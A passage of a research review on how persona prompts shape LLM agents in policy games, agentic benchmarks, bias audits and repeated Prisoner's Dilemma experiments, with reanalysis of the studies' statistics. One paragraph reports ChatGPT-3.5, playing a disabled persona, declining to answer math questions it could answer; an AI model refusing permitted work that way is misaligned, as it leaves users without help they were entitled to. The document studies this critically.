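It is less clear whether base models would fix the election maps. Kang and colleagues did not simulate votes, and they chose stories to match the survey respondents' demographics, including party. If the base models had written too many Democrats, this matching would have corrected the balance. Li and colleagues had no such correction, because their personas' politics came from the model. The interview also includes direct questions about political views, so the model has less to guess when it answers as the character. A fair test would simulate the same elections with base-model stories, without matching on party.

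It is safer to enrich a persona with details from real people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) built personas from records of people's behaviour and used them to predict how demographic groups would answer surveys. Personas built from records in an unrelated domain rarely did better than a prompt that stated a single attribute, partly because the researchers had to infer the people's demographics and often got them wrong. Using the true demographics helped considerably. When the records were answers to other survey questions, the predictions improved with more answers, as they did for the digital twins that had relevant survey records.

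## Role and identity labels in policy games and agent tasks

Policy simulations often give each agent both a role, such as a factory owner or a regulator, and a set of payoffs. If the role suggests one action and the payoffs favour another, the model has to weigh the two, and persona prompts rarely contain a rule for doing so. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests this conflict on four open models that are small and old by current standards: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

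### A climate game with four players

An industrialist chooses whether to pollute or produce cleanly, a government whether to regulate or do nothing, an activist whether to campaign or stay quiet, and a citizen whether to buy green or cheap goods. Each player chooses once, without seeing what the others do. The same model plays all four roles in separate calls. Each of the 53 scenarios has a short story and payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions.

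The researchers varied whether the agents had personas and whether they saw the full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. With personas, the industrialist's prompt describes someone who runs a manufacturing conglomerate, prefers "profitability and flexibility", and could face harsh regulation after repeated scandals. Without personas, each agent is a numbered player "in a strategic game". Each model played every scenario five times under each of the four combinations.

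Manoranjan and Gaikwad measured how often the players' joint choice was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The table shows some of the industrialist's payoffs in a debt crisis scenario.

| What the other three players do | Pollute | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation, no campaign, cheap goods | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| No regulation, no campaign, green goods | 14.0 | 1.5 |
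| Regulation, campaign, cheap goods | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Regulation, campaign, green goods | 9.5 | 3.0 |

Polluting earns the industrialist more points in every row, and also in the four combinations not shown. The all-green outcome in the last row is not an equilibrium, because the industrialist would gain 6.5 points by switching to polluting. The all-selfish outcome in the first row is an equilibrium if each of the other three players would also lose by switching.

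In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the all-selfish outcome was an equilibrium and the all-green outcome was not. In the other 41, it was the other way round.

### The 12 scenarios that rewarded self-interest

In these scenarios, the models almost never reached an equilibrium unless the researchers both removed the personas and showed the payoffs. With both changes, Qwen-32B reached one in 90% of its 60 games and Qwen-7B in 65%. Under the other three combinations of persona and payoff settings, Qwen-32B never reached one and Qwen-7B did so in at most 6.7% of games. Llama and Mistral never reached one under any combination.

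One agent can make all four fail, so a score of zero does not mean that every agent ignored the payoffs. If each agent independently made the selfish choice 80% of the time, all four would do so in only 41% of games.

The payoffs still affected agents that had personas. When the payoffs were hidden, all four agents with personas chose the green action in 28% to 58% of games, depending on the model. When the payoffs were visible, this never happened, but no game reached an equilibrium either, so every game ended in a mix of green and selfish actions. In one published example, Qwen-7B's industrialist had a persona, saw the payoffs and polluted, citing the 15 and 14 points on offer. If the activist in such a game campaigned, as activists do, the outcome would be mixed. The personas kept the group from the equilibrium, but "overrides" is too strong a word for their effect on the incentives in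 these games.

Some green choices seem to reflect the model's own default rather than a stereotype of the role. In another example, with hidden payoffs and a severe economic crisis, Qwen-7B's industrialist chose clean production on the grounds that the role required balancing profit with "long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility". The persona mentions neither, and a stereotypical industrialist would probably have polluted. The model's default was already fairly green, since all four agents chose the green action in 15% to 27% of games with no personas and hidden payoffs.

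It is also unclear which equilibria the Qwen models found. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's statistical analysis counts every equilibrium the models found in these 12 scenarios as the all-selfish outcome, but the paper's table of outcomes records no all-selfish games. Some scenarios may have had other equilibria.

### The 41 scenarios that rewarded green choices

When the green outcome was an equilibrium, removing the personas and showing the payoffs had the opposite effect. The table shows the percentage of games that reached an equilibrium.

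| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs shown | No personas, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 96.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |

Without personas, Qwen-32B fell from 96.1% to 16.6% once it could see the payoffs. With personas, it fell only from 89.3% to 74.6%.

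Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that the Qwen models follow payoffs when nothing in the prompt gives them an identity. These figures are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because an agent that followed payoffs well should find the equilibrium in both kinds of scenario. Qwen-32B may associate the phrase "strategic game" with textbook dilemmas in which players betray each other, and so lean towards the selfish action whatever the table contains. That would also be stereotype completion, prompted by the setting, much like the habits that came with a medical or technical story. Alternatively, the model may have misread the 16-row table, or the four agents may have aimed for different equilibria.

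Across all 53 scenarios with visible payoffs, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium more often with personas (57.7%) than without them (33.2%). This ranking depends on the mix of scenarios. With equal numbers of each kind, it would reverse, to about 37% with personas and 53% without.

The researchers also report that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were all-green, and take this as evidence that personas steer agents towards socially preferred outcomes. This figure adds little to the other results, because agents with personas reached almost no equilibria in the 12 self-interest scenarios. Nearly all their equilibria therefore had to come from the 41 green scenarios.

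### Seven ways to write the personas

Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven wordings of the personas to see whether the results depended on one set. They described the roles in more detail in one version, gave only the role names in another, and replaced the names with near-synonyms in a third, such as "Business Leader" for "Industrialist". In another, they exaggerated each role, so that the industrialist cared only about profit and saw regulation as a threat. Across the seven wordings, each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different types of outcome, depending on the model, and some scenarios produced five.

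Some of the versions changed the prompt's meaning as well as its wording, so not all of this variation is prompt sensitivity. An industrialist who cares only about profit should behave differently from one who worries about scandals. Some of the variation may also be chance, since the models chose with a little randomness and the study does not report how many types of outcome one wording produces when repeated. The four models varied by similar amounts according to a statistical test, but the cause of the variation can't be determined from that result.

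One version kept the original personas and added an instruction to maximize the numerical payoff and use the persona "only for stylistic reasoning". This version tests whether a stated decision rule is enough to overcome the role, so its results would have been the most informative. However, the study does not report results separately for each wording.

### Mistake or obedience?

Whether an industrialist who produces cleanly has made a mistake depends partly on what the payoffs mean. In game theory, a payoff includes everything the player cares about, so the 3.0 and the 9.5 in the debt crisis already reflect any concern for reputation or the environment, and choosing the 3.0 is an error. If the numbers are only profits, a person who fears scandal might sensibly accept less.

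The instructions also differed between the conditions. The researchers told players without personas to choose "based on the payoff information provided", but asked players with personas only for a concrete action. Removing the persona therefore also meant adding a decision rule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. On this evidence, the agents with personas look more obedient than irrational, since their prompt contained a character and a table of numbers but no instruction about which should take priority.

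According to the study's appendix, agents with visible payoffs were instructed to find a Nash equilibrium. If agents with personas also received this instruction, they failed to follow it. However, the prompt template in the same appendix doesn't include it.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad use equilibrium only to gauge how agents respond to incentives, not as the right answer. Even so, someone who simulates a carbon tax to see how firms react has a problem if the agents' choices depend more on their job titles than on the tax. An explicit rule might help, such as "Choose the higher payoff unless the difference is less than 2 points, in which case avoid scandal."

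### Labels that have nothing to do with the task

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested labels that should make no difference to the task, unlike an industrialist's role in a decision about pollution. They gave agents 23 identities, covering gender, race or origin, religion and profession, and had them do five kinds of task: household chores in a text world, online shopping, a card game, operating a computer through typed commands, and querying a database. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

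Except in the baseline, each session began with a short exchange in which the user assigned the identity and the assistant agreed to help. The largest loss was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell 26.2 percentage points, from 71.2 to 45.0, with the identity "from Africa".

| Identity | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
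| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Some of the changes fit human stereotypes. On household chores, GPT-4o-mini scored 12% below its baseline with a male persona and 8% above it with a female one, and it did worse as a labourer than in any other profession. DeepSeek-V3 did better at chores as a doctor, which fits a general association between status and competence.

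Many other changes do not fit stereotypes. The White identity produced the lowest card game score in Qwen3-235B and the highest in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 lost 26.2 points as someone from Africa but only 5.6 as a Black person, although a racial stereotype should affect both. Its card game score also fell to 48.5 as a Christian, while GPT-4o-mini's improved slightly. Qwen3-235B did best at chores as a student and worse as a software developer.

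### How much of this is noise?

Cao and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This removes most of the randomness between runs of the same prompt, but it does not make a small test reliable, because an irrelevant change in the prompt can still alter the course of a whole card game. The researchers report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and no comparison with a neutral identity such as "a person".

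They also don't report how many tasks they used. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives standard test sizes for all five kinds of task, and the household, computer and database scores match these sizes. The next table compares the largest change for any race or origin with the difference chance would typically produce between two runs on separate sets of tasks. For this estimate, each card game counts as a win or loss.

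| Task | Standard number of tests | Largest change (points) | Typical chance difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 26.2 | 15 |
| Household chores | 50 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Computer commands | 144 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Shopping | 200 | 3.0 | – |
| Database | 300 | 2.7 | 4 |

None of the largest changes reaches twice the difference expected by chance, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each is the most extreme of 18 comparisons. The estimate of the chance difference is rough and probably somewhat too high, since every identity presumably faced the same tasks. If the card game test consisted of 20 games, a loss of 26.2 points is about five games. The gap between the man and the woman on household chores is five tasks out of 50.

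Cao and colleagues suggest that tasks requiring strategy and planning are more vulnerable to personas than technical ones. A simpler explanation is that the tests differ in size, and results on small tests fluctuate more.

In the card game, 17 of the 18 scores with a race or origin are below the model's baseline. The opening exchange may well have made the models play worse, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because all six comparisons for a model share one baseline, which may have been high by chance. The study does not establish that any particular identity was responsible.

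### Firmer evidence from reasoning questions

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) handled noise much better in an earlier study, *Bias Runs Deep*. They gave 19 identities to four models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. Because answers varied even with deterministic decoding, they averaged each score over nine runs, three for each of three persona wordings. They also ran significance tests and included "a human" as a neutral identity, which scored about the same as no persona.

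ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when prompted to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors in the disabled role, it declined to answer, often citing the disability. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. GPT-4-Turbo was less biased, but 8 of the 19 identities still lowered its score on at least one set of questions.

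The identities "a man" and "a woman" caused no significant overall drop in ChatGPT-3.5's score, but "a religious person" lowered it by more than 35%. One of the persona wordings asked for answers that mirror the character's "knowledge and abilities", which could invite lower scores, but it did not say that religious people know less chemistry, so the model must have supplied that idea. The experiment is better evidence of stereotypes than the agent scores are, although the models are now very old and the questions did not require them to act.

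Some newer evidence suggests that a label can change how an agent interacts with others. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that some agents with a demographic identity held on to their positions more than agents without one. Ten combinations of model and identity showed a significant effect on all three benchmarks, and in all ten the agent became more persistent. Most of the ten involved the labels "Black" and "Older", and the effect appeared mainly in small Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models.

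### Everyday choices with no right answer

Benchmarks can reveal bias only when it lowers a score. In many everyday decisions, either option is reasonable, so bias shows up only in comparisons between groups. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) introduced a method for making such comparisons with simulated agents. It found larger differences between groups in GPT-4o than in earlier models, even though GPT-4o showed little bias when asked about the groups directly.

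*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to hundreds of scenarios based on the American Time Use Survey. GPT-5.4 wrote each scenario, with two reasonable actions and no hint of which groups the test would compare. It then wrote 20 short personas for each race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an action as each persona.

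In one scenario, a person with a spreading rash can either book a clinic appointment in an app or call a smaller clinic nearby. In another, someone who urgently needs childcare can either reserve a place at a large centre online or text a home-based provider. The table shows how many of the 20 personas in each group chose the online option.

| Group | Clinic appointment | Childcare place |
|---|---|---|
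| Asian | 18 | 8 |
| White | 13 | 9 |
| Black | 11 | 4 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 5 | 1 |
| Pacific Islander | 0 | 1 |
| Native American | 0 | 1 |

Alexander and colleagues collected 506 cases with a statistically significant difference between groups. They were looking for such cases, so the number can't be used to estimate how common they are. When a scenario produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 wrote a new one for the same activity, with up to three attempts. But chance can't explain most of the cases. If no real differences existed, three attempts at the usual 5% threshold would have produced only about 115 cases across the 804 combinations of activity and type of group.

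Three patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy. For example, 18 of 20 waited for an enclosed window at a government office instead of using an open desk, compared with 7 male and 8 female personas. Very conservative personas preferred paper to digital tools. Only 5 of 20 completed a census form online, while every persona in the other four political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels less often than White, Black and Asian ones (39.9% versus 57.4% over 20 cases), though this pattern is only just statistically significant.

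The personas within a group were also too similar. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice.

Much of the stereotyping may have happened before any agent made a decision. The persona-writing prompt asked GPT-5.4 to include the character's attitude to the scenario's underlying question, such as whether the person prefers an available appointment or a familiar contact. As with the generated life stories, the model filled in missing details both when it wrote the persona and when it acted as that persona, so it could give a Native American persona a preference for phone calls and then act on it.

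This also affects the comparison with other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max ranked the groups in broadly the same order as GPT-5.4 in 92.8% and 94.1% of 306 cases. But they used the personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so they may have followed the preferences in the text. A cleaner test would keep each biography the same and change only the group label.

### What people made of the differences

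The researchers showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case was more worth investigating. Two people judging the same pair chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Overall, though, participants gave higher priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases where a whole group acted alike. The size of the difference between groups affected their choices only for political ideology.

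Many participants took the simulated choices as information about real people, despite a reminder that both cases were simulations. They then judged whether the behaviour seemed believable, often using their own stereotypes. In one case, a stranger tries the door handle of a house, and 16 of 20 female personas set off an outdoor siren, compared with 3 of 20 male personas. One participant objected that this made women seem afraid of anyone at the door, while another thought it "definitely fits". In the other case, male personas called caregivers more often than female personas did, and a participant doubted the numbers, saying women are "more attentive to children's needs". A developer who asks people whether simulated characters seem realistic may therefore miss the stereotypes those people share.

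## One persona in three formats in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Changing a persona's layout is a cleaner test of prompt sensitivity than adding an identity label or rewording a role. A label gives the model new information, even if it is irrelevant to the task, and several of the seven wordings of the climate game's roles changed what the roles meant. A person would learn the same things about a character from a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote one persona in these three formats and had agents with that persona play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost all the time in two of the formats and mostly defected in the third.

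In each round of this game, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points.

| Own choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but each gets only 1 point if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. The agents played ten rounds, knew the number in advance, and saw earlier results before each choice.

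The persona is a strategic player, described in four points.

| Point | Prose | Bullet list | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | As in the list, labelled "Goal" |
| Observation | "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | As in the list, labelled "Observation focus" |
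| Method | "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | As in the list, labelled "Strategy" |
| Manner | "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | As in the list, labelled "Style" |

In each format, four models played 30 games against a copy of themselves with the same persona. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its decisions with the persona in prose, 23.0% with it in bullets and 97.0% with it in a table. The next table shows how much cooperation changed between formats, in percentage points.

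| Change of format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Prose produced the most cooperation in all four models. The table produced almost as much cooperation as prose in GPT-5.2 but as little as bullets in Gemini. DeepSeek's cooperation hardly changed with the format, so a researcher who had tested only that model would have concluded that layout doesn't matter much.

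### Two strategies that fit the persona

The persona's aim supports steady cooperation. Two agents who always cooperate earn 30 points each over ten rounds, and no other way of playing gives the pair a higher total.

A player studying the opponent for exploitable patterns has a reason to defect early, because a player who always cooperates can't find out whether the opponent would retaliate against defection. Suppose the player defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the opponent retaliates by defecting in round 2, the player cooperates from then on. Otherwise, the player defects in all eight remaining rounds.

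Against an opponent who always cooperates, this test earns 5 + 3 + 8 × 5 = 48 points instead of 30. Against Tit-for-Tat, a program that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, it earns 5 + 0 + 8 × 3 = 29 instead of 30. The test gains 18 points against the first opponent and loses 1 against the second, so in a mix of the two it raises the average score if more than one in 19 opponents always cooperates.

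The same strategy fails against a copy of itself. Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. Each then concludes that the other doesn't retaliate, and both defect for the rest of the game, which leaves them with 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 points each.

A third strategy, defecting in every round, also fits and is the textbook game-theory solution. Both players know that round 10 is the last, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

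None of the three versions of the persona contains a rule for choosing among these strategies. In the formula from the first section, the persona leaves weight on several decision rules, and the layout seems to affect how the model divides that weight among them.

### How one defection spreads

When two agents play each other, each one's choice becomes part of the other's input in the next round. The table shows two imaginary pairs that cooperate until one player defects in round 3. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first player's move is listed first.

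| How both players respond | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rounds 6–10 | Cooperation over the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the other's last move | C C | D C | C D | D C | Keep alternating | 60% |
| Defect for good after any defection | C C | D C | D D | D D | D D | 25% |

If the first player had faced a program that always cooperates and had gone straight back to cooperating, the defection would have changed only one of its ten choices.

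The pair earns 6 points in a round when both agents cooperate, 5 when only one does, and 2 when neither does, so the published average cooperation rates and payoffs are enough to calculate how often GPT-5.2's two agents made different choices. With the persona in bullets, they differed in only 16 to 26 of 300 rounds, or less than once per game on average, so they rarely alternated. Both defected in about 220 rounds.

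The games also varied widely. The confidence interval for the 75-point fall runs from 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between games. The largest standard deviation possible with an average of 23% is 42 points, so most games were probably either cooperative nearly throughout or hostile from the first round or two.

In DeepSeek's games, changing the persona from prose to bullets added only eight defections across 600 decisions, and these do not appear to have spread. The payoffs suggest that the partner cooperated in each of those rounds and that no mutual defection followed. Some of the eight may have come in round 10, when nobody could retaliate.

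### Sensitivity against programs and against a copy

To measure how interaction changes the effect of format, the researchers also had each model play four simple programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and the fourth is Tit-for-Tat. They took the change in cooperation between two formats against each program, ignored its sign, and averaged over the four. They call this average the sensitivity against fixed opponents, and subtract it from the sensitivity when two agents play each other:

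$$A = S^{\text{LLM}} - S^{\text{fixed}}$$

For GPT-5.2, switching the persona from prose to bullets gives 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481. Play between two agents amplifies the effect of format if the result is positive and weakens it if the result is negative.

| Formats compared | Opponent | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and bullets | Programs | 0.271 | 0.315 | 0.070 | 0.101 |
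| Prose and bullets | A copy | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.357 | 0.013 |
| Prose and table | Programs | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Prose and table | A copy | 0.012 | 0.143 | 0.360 | 0.077 |

The study's main text compares only prose and bullets, where three models show amplification and DeepSeek shows the opposite. The appendix compares prose with the table, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show weakening instead. This weakening is larger than the amplification with bullets for GPT-5.2 and smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5. Amplification therefore depends on which two formats are compared as well as on the model.

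GPT-5.2's behaviour with the table persona looks especially odd at first. An earlier paper from the same group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports that the table agent earned 2.00 points per round more than the prose agent against a program that always cooperates. Defecting against this program earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the prose agent must have cooperated in practically every round and the table agent in practically none. The bullet agent's payoff implies that it cooperated about 73% of the time. But two table agents playing each other cooperated 97% of the time.

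A clever strategist would play this way, exploiting a weak opponent but cooperating with an equal. One possible reason is that the table labels the long-term payoff as the goal and competitiveness as style, whereas the bullet list gives all four points equal rank. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The prompts also differed in a way that makes amplification hard to interpret. Agents facing a program were told that the opponent follows an unknown fixed policy, while agents facing each other were told that the opponent is another model with "the same prompt framing". An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does has a good reason to cooperate from the start. The gap between 0.271 and 0.752 may therefore reflect both the spread of defections and what the agents were told about their opponent. Telling an agent that it faces a copy while a program makes the moves would separate the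 two effects.

### Could something other than layout explain it?

The versions differ slightly in wording. The prose begins with "You are a strategic participant", while the list begins with "Persona profile". More importantly, "while staying competitive" is a qualification in the prose but a separate command in the list. That could make an agent more aggressive, so the 75-point difference between prose and bullets can't be attributed to layout alone.

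GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by 74 points between the bullets and the table. This difference is harder to explain by wording, because both versions contain the same four phrases and the table adds only a heading row and four labels. It is therefore better evidence for an effect of format than the headline result.

However, Ye and colleagues wrote only one version of the persona in each format. A bullet list with the points in another order might have produced different results, so the experiment does not show that bullet lists in general make agents less cooperative.

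Unreadable replies may also have skewed the results. Agents had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with an action and a short reason. If the program could not read a reply after one retry, it recorded a defection. A format that caused more unreadable replies would have made agents look less cooperative. According to their earlier paper, the researchers logged whether each reply was readable, but neither paper reports how often replies failed.

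About 450 of 600 replies would have had to fail to produce the whole fall directly, which is very unlikely for GPT-5.2 and a reply with two fields. But far fewer failures could cause a large fall if defections spread. One early failure per game, or only 5% of replies, would be enough to start a collapse in every game. The games against the cooperative program make this explanation less likely, because the bullet agent also defected in about a quarter of its choices there, with no retaliation to spread an error. The researchers have released their data, so the failure rate should be easy to check.

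### Other ways of presenting the same game

Ye and colleagues also kept the persona in prose and changed how they described the game. One version used the standard terms, one described the choices as cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person, and one described the choice in terms of risk. The largest effect on cooperation between two agents was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the other models. They also varied whether agents saw the history of the game as a table or as sentences, and with or without summary statistics. This shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points for GPT-5.2. The largest shift for any model was Gemini's 13.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

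The GPT-5.2 results suggest that wording mattered more than these figures show. Moral language raised the model's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard terms. Since cooperation can't exceed 100%, it must have been 80.7% or less with the standard terms. In the main experiment, it was 98.2% with the prose persona, so the same persona in the same game produced results at least 17.5 points apart in two experiments.

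One possible cause is the text around the persona. The main experiment's prompt asks for "a reasonable action", while the standard description of the game tells agents to maximize their total points. The difference in this unplanned comparison is nearly as large as the effect of moral language.

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes experiments by Proverbio and colleagues in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages. The models' behaviour depended on the language as well as the payoffs, much as GPT-4's request in the 11–20 game changed between English and Chinese.

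Format can also affect whom an agent interacts with. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, and wrote the agents' profiles as bullets or as prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, with both formats in 99.7% of matched decisions. But with prose, its agents interacted with people from other opinion groups 5.15 percentage points more often, and the resulting network was less divided by opinion. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, prose reduced contact between groups by 7.35 points.

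GPT-5.2's agents picked the same target in only 55.1% of matched decisions, but that figure exaggerates the effect of format. The measure counts two decisions as different even when neither has a target, as when an agent writes a new post in both versions. The study also doesn't report how often agents pick the same target in two runs with identical profiles.

### Interviews, names and stereotypes

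A persona's wording can also affect how much the model relies on stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) drew nine ways of writing a demographic persona from 47 earlier papers, combining three ways of introducing the character with three ways of indicating the group.

| Introducing the character | Indicating the group |
|---|---|
| Direct: "You are..." | Name: "Ms. Garcia" |
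| Third person: "Think of..." | Description: "a Hispanic woman" |
| Interview: the character answers questions about their identity | Category and value: "a person of gender 'female'" |

Five open models, from OLMo-2-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, then wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as people from 15 groups. The researchers counted the words that a model used significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. For example, the models often described Black personas with words like "resilience". Names and the interview format each reduced the number of such words in all five models.

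The prompt format had its largest effect on the language of the responses. With English prompts of the type "Think of a Hispanic woman", 98.8% of OLMo-2-32B's self-descriptions were not in English. With the same group description in the interview format, all of them were in English. Each prompt type had two phrasings, but switching between them had no significant effect on how unevenly the models treated the groups.

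Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they convey less about a person's group. A model may not connect a surname with the intended group, and the models sometimes described people with surnames common among Black Americans as residents of France. Lutz and colleagues recommend both names and interviews for making simulated opinions more accurate, but the survey results for OLMo-2-7B, their best model, support only interviews. With names, the distance between its answers and real people's was 0.14 in every format. With explicit descriptions, the distance fell from 0.14 to 0.12 in the interview format. Random answers had a distance of 0.25.

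### One identity, six cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied cues to the user's identity rather than the agent's. For example, a name, an explicit statement or a writing style can indicate that the user is a woman. They tested names and explicit statements in both the system prompt and the user's message, and also tested earlier conversations written by real people or by a language model. Seven models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-4o-mini, answered 1,666 questions on topics such as health, salaries and who was at fault in a dispute.

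Conclusions about bias varied greatly with the choice of cue, even though answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. The researchers compared age groups, genders and ethnic groups on each of eight tasks, for 24 comparisons per cue.

| Cue | Comparisons with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversations written by real people | 9 of 24 |
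| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

As with the digital twins, a high correlation can come from differences between the questions, because some get a "yes" far more often than others no matter who asks. The cues can still affect each group quite differently.

Real conversations often led to higher scores for Black users than for White users, but explicit statements reversed the order on two tasks. Older users received salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

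The counts measure statistical significance rather than the size of the bias, and with more than ten million answers, even small differences can be significant. Names also can't identify a user as non-binary, which limits how many differences they could produce. Still, a researcher would have found almost no bias in these models using only names, but bias nearly everywhere using only explicit statements.

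### Order and placement

As *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts, researchers noticed early on that GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the order of the examples in its prompt. Later models depend less on carefully arranged examples, but their behavior can still change with the phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools.

Few studies test the order of attributes within a persona. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) reordered the statements in user profiles by how positive they were, without changing their content, and reports better dialogue. Most studies use a single order. Suchecki and Florès always put 21 personal values at the end of the persona, directly before the question, and name this as a limitation. Those values influenced the models' answers far more than they influenced people's. Their position may have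 contributed, and shuffling the attributes would show by how much.

The order of questions and answer options can affect some models' responses. *CAPE* (2025) rearranged the questions in a personality test that models took in one conversation. Scores stayed stable for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo but shifted for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the order of answer options affected simulated survey responses. Lutz and colleagues did not vary that order, so it may have affected their opinion scores.

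Evidence on where to put a persona is contradictory. Weeber and colleagues found that personas had stronger effects in the user's message than in the system prompt, perhaps because the message comes later. They acknowledge that Neumann and colleagues found more bias with the system prompt.

Tests with other kinds of instructions are also inconclusive. Eliav placed up to 160 writing rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With all 160, the system prompt worked better for two of five models, worse for two, and no differently for the fifth. In *SCOPE* (2025), an agent solved 46.1% of a set of research tasks with its guidelines in the system prompt and 41.2% with them in the user's message. These percentages fit a test of 165 tasks, so the gap is eight tasks and could easily be chance. Splitting the guidelines between the two places gave 35.8%, not much better than the 32.7%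 with no guidelines.

### Are newer models more stable?

Formatting used to have large effects even on questions with a correct answer. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and accuracy varied by up to 76 points on some models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-2-70B-chat's score varied by 45 points between its best and worst prompts, and that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored highest in a test of 20 models on 39 tasks.

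Newer and larger models were less sensitive to how a prompt is written in several comparisons. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models in the same family get larger, and that chat models are less sensitive than their base models. Adding a single example to the prompt also reduces sensitivity substantially. Eliav cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found more capable models less sensitive to format, though no format was best everywhere. Eliav also tested newer models and found that none did reliably better when the rules had headings and bullet points, though one open model with 35 billion parameters did better with plain text.

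The trend has exceptions. In *Promptception* (2025), which tested models on questions about images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive to wording than open models with 7 to 38 billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that training the two proprietary models to follow instructions closely makes them react to small changes in those instructions. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that adding irrelevant details to a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, often lowered performance on tasks, even in the largest models.

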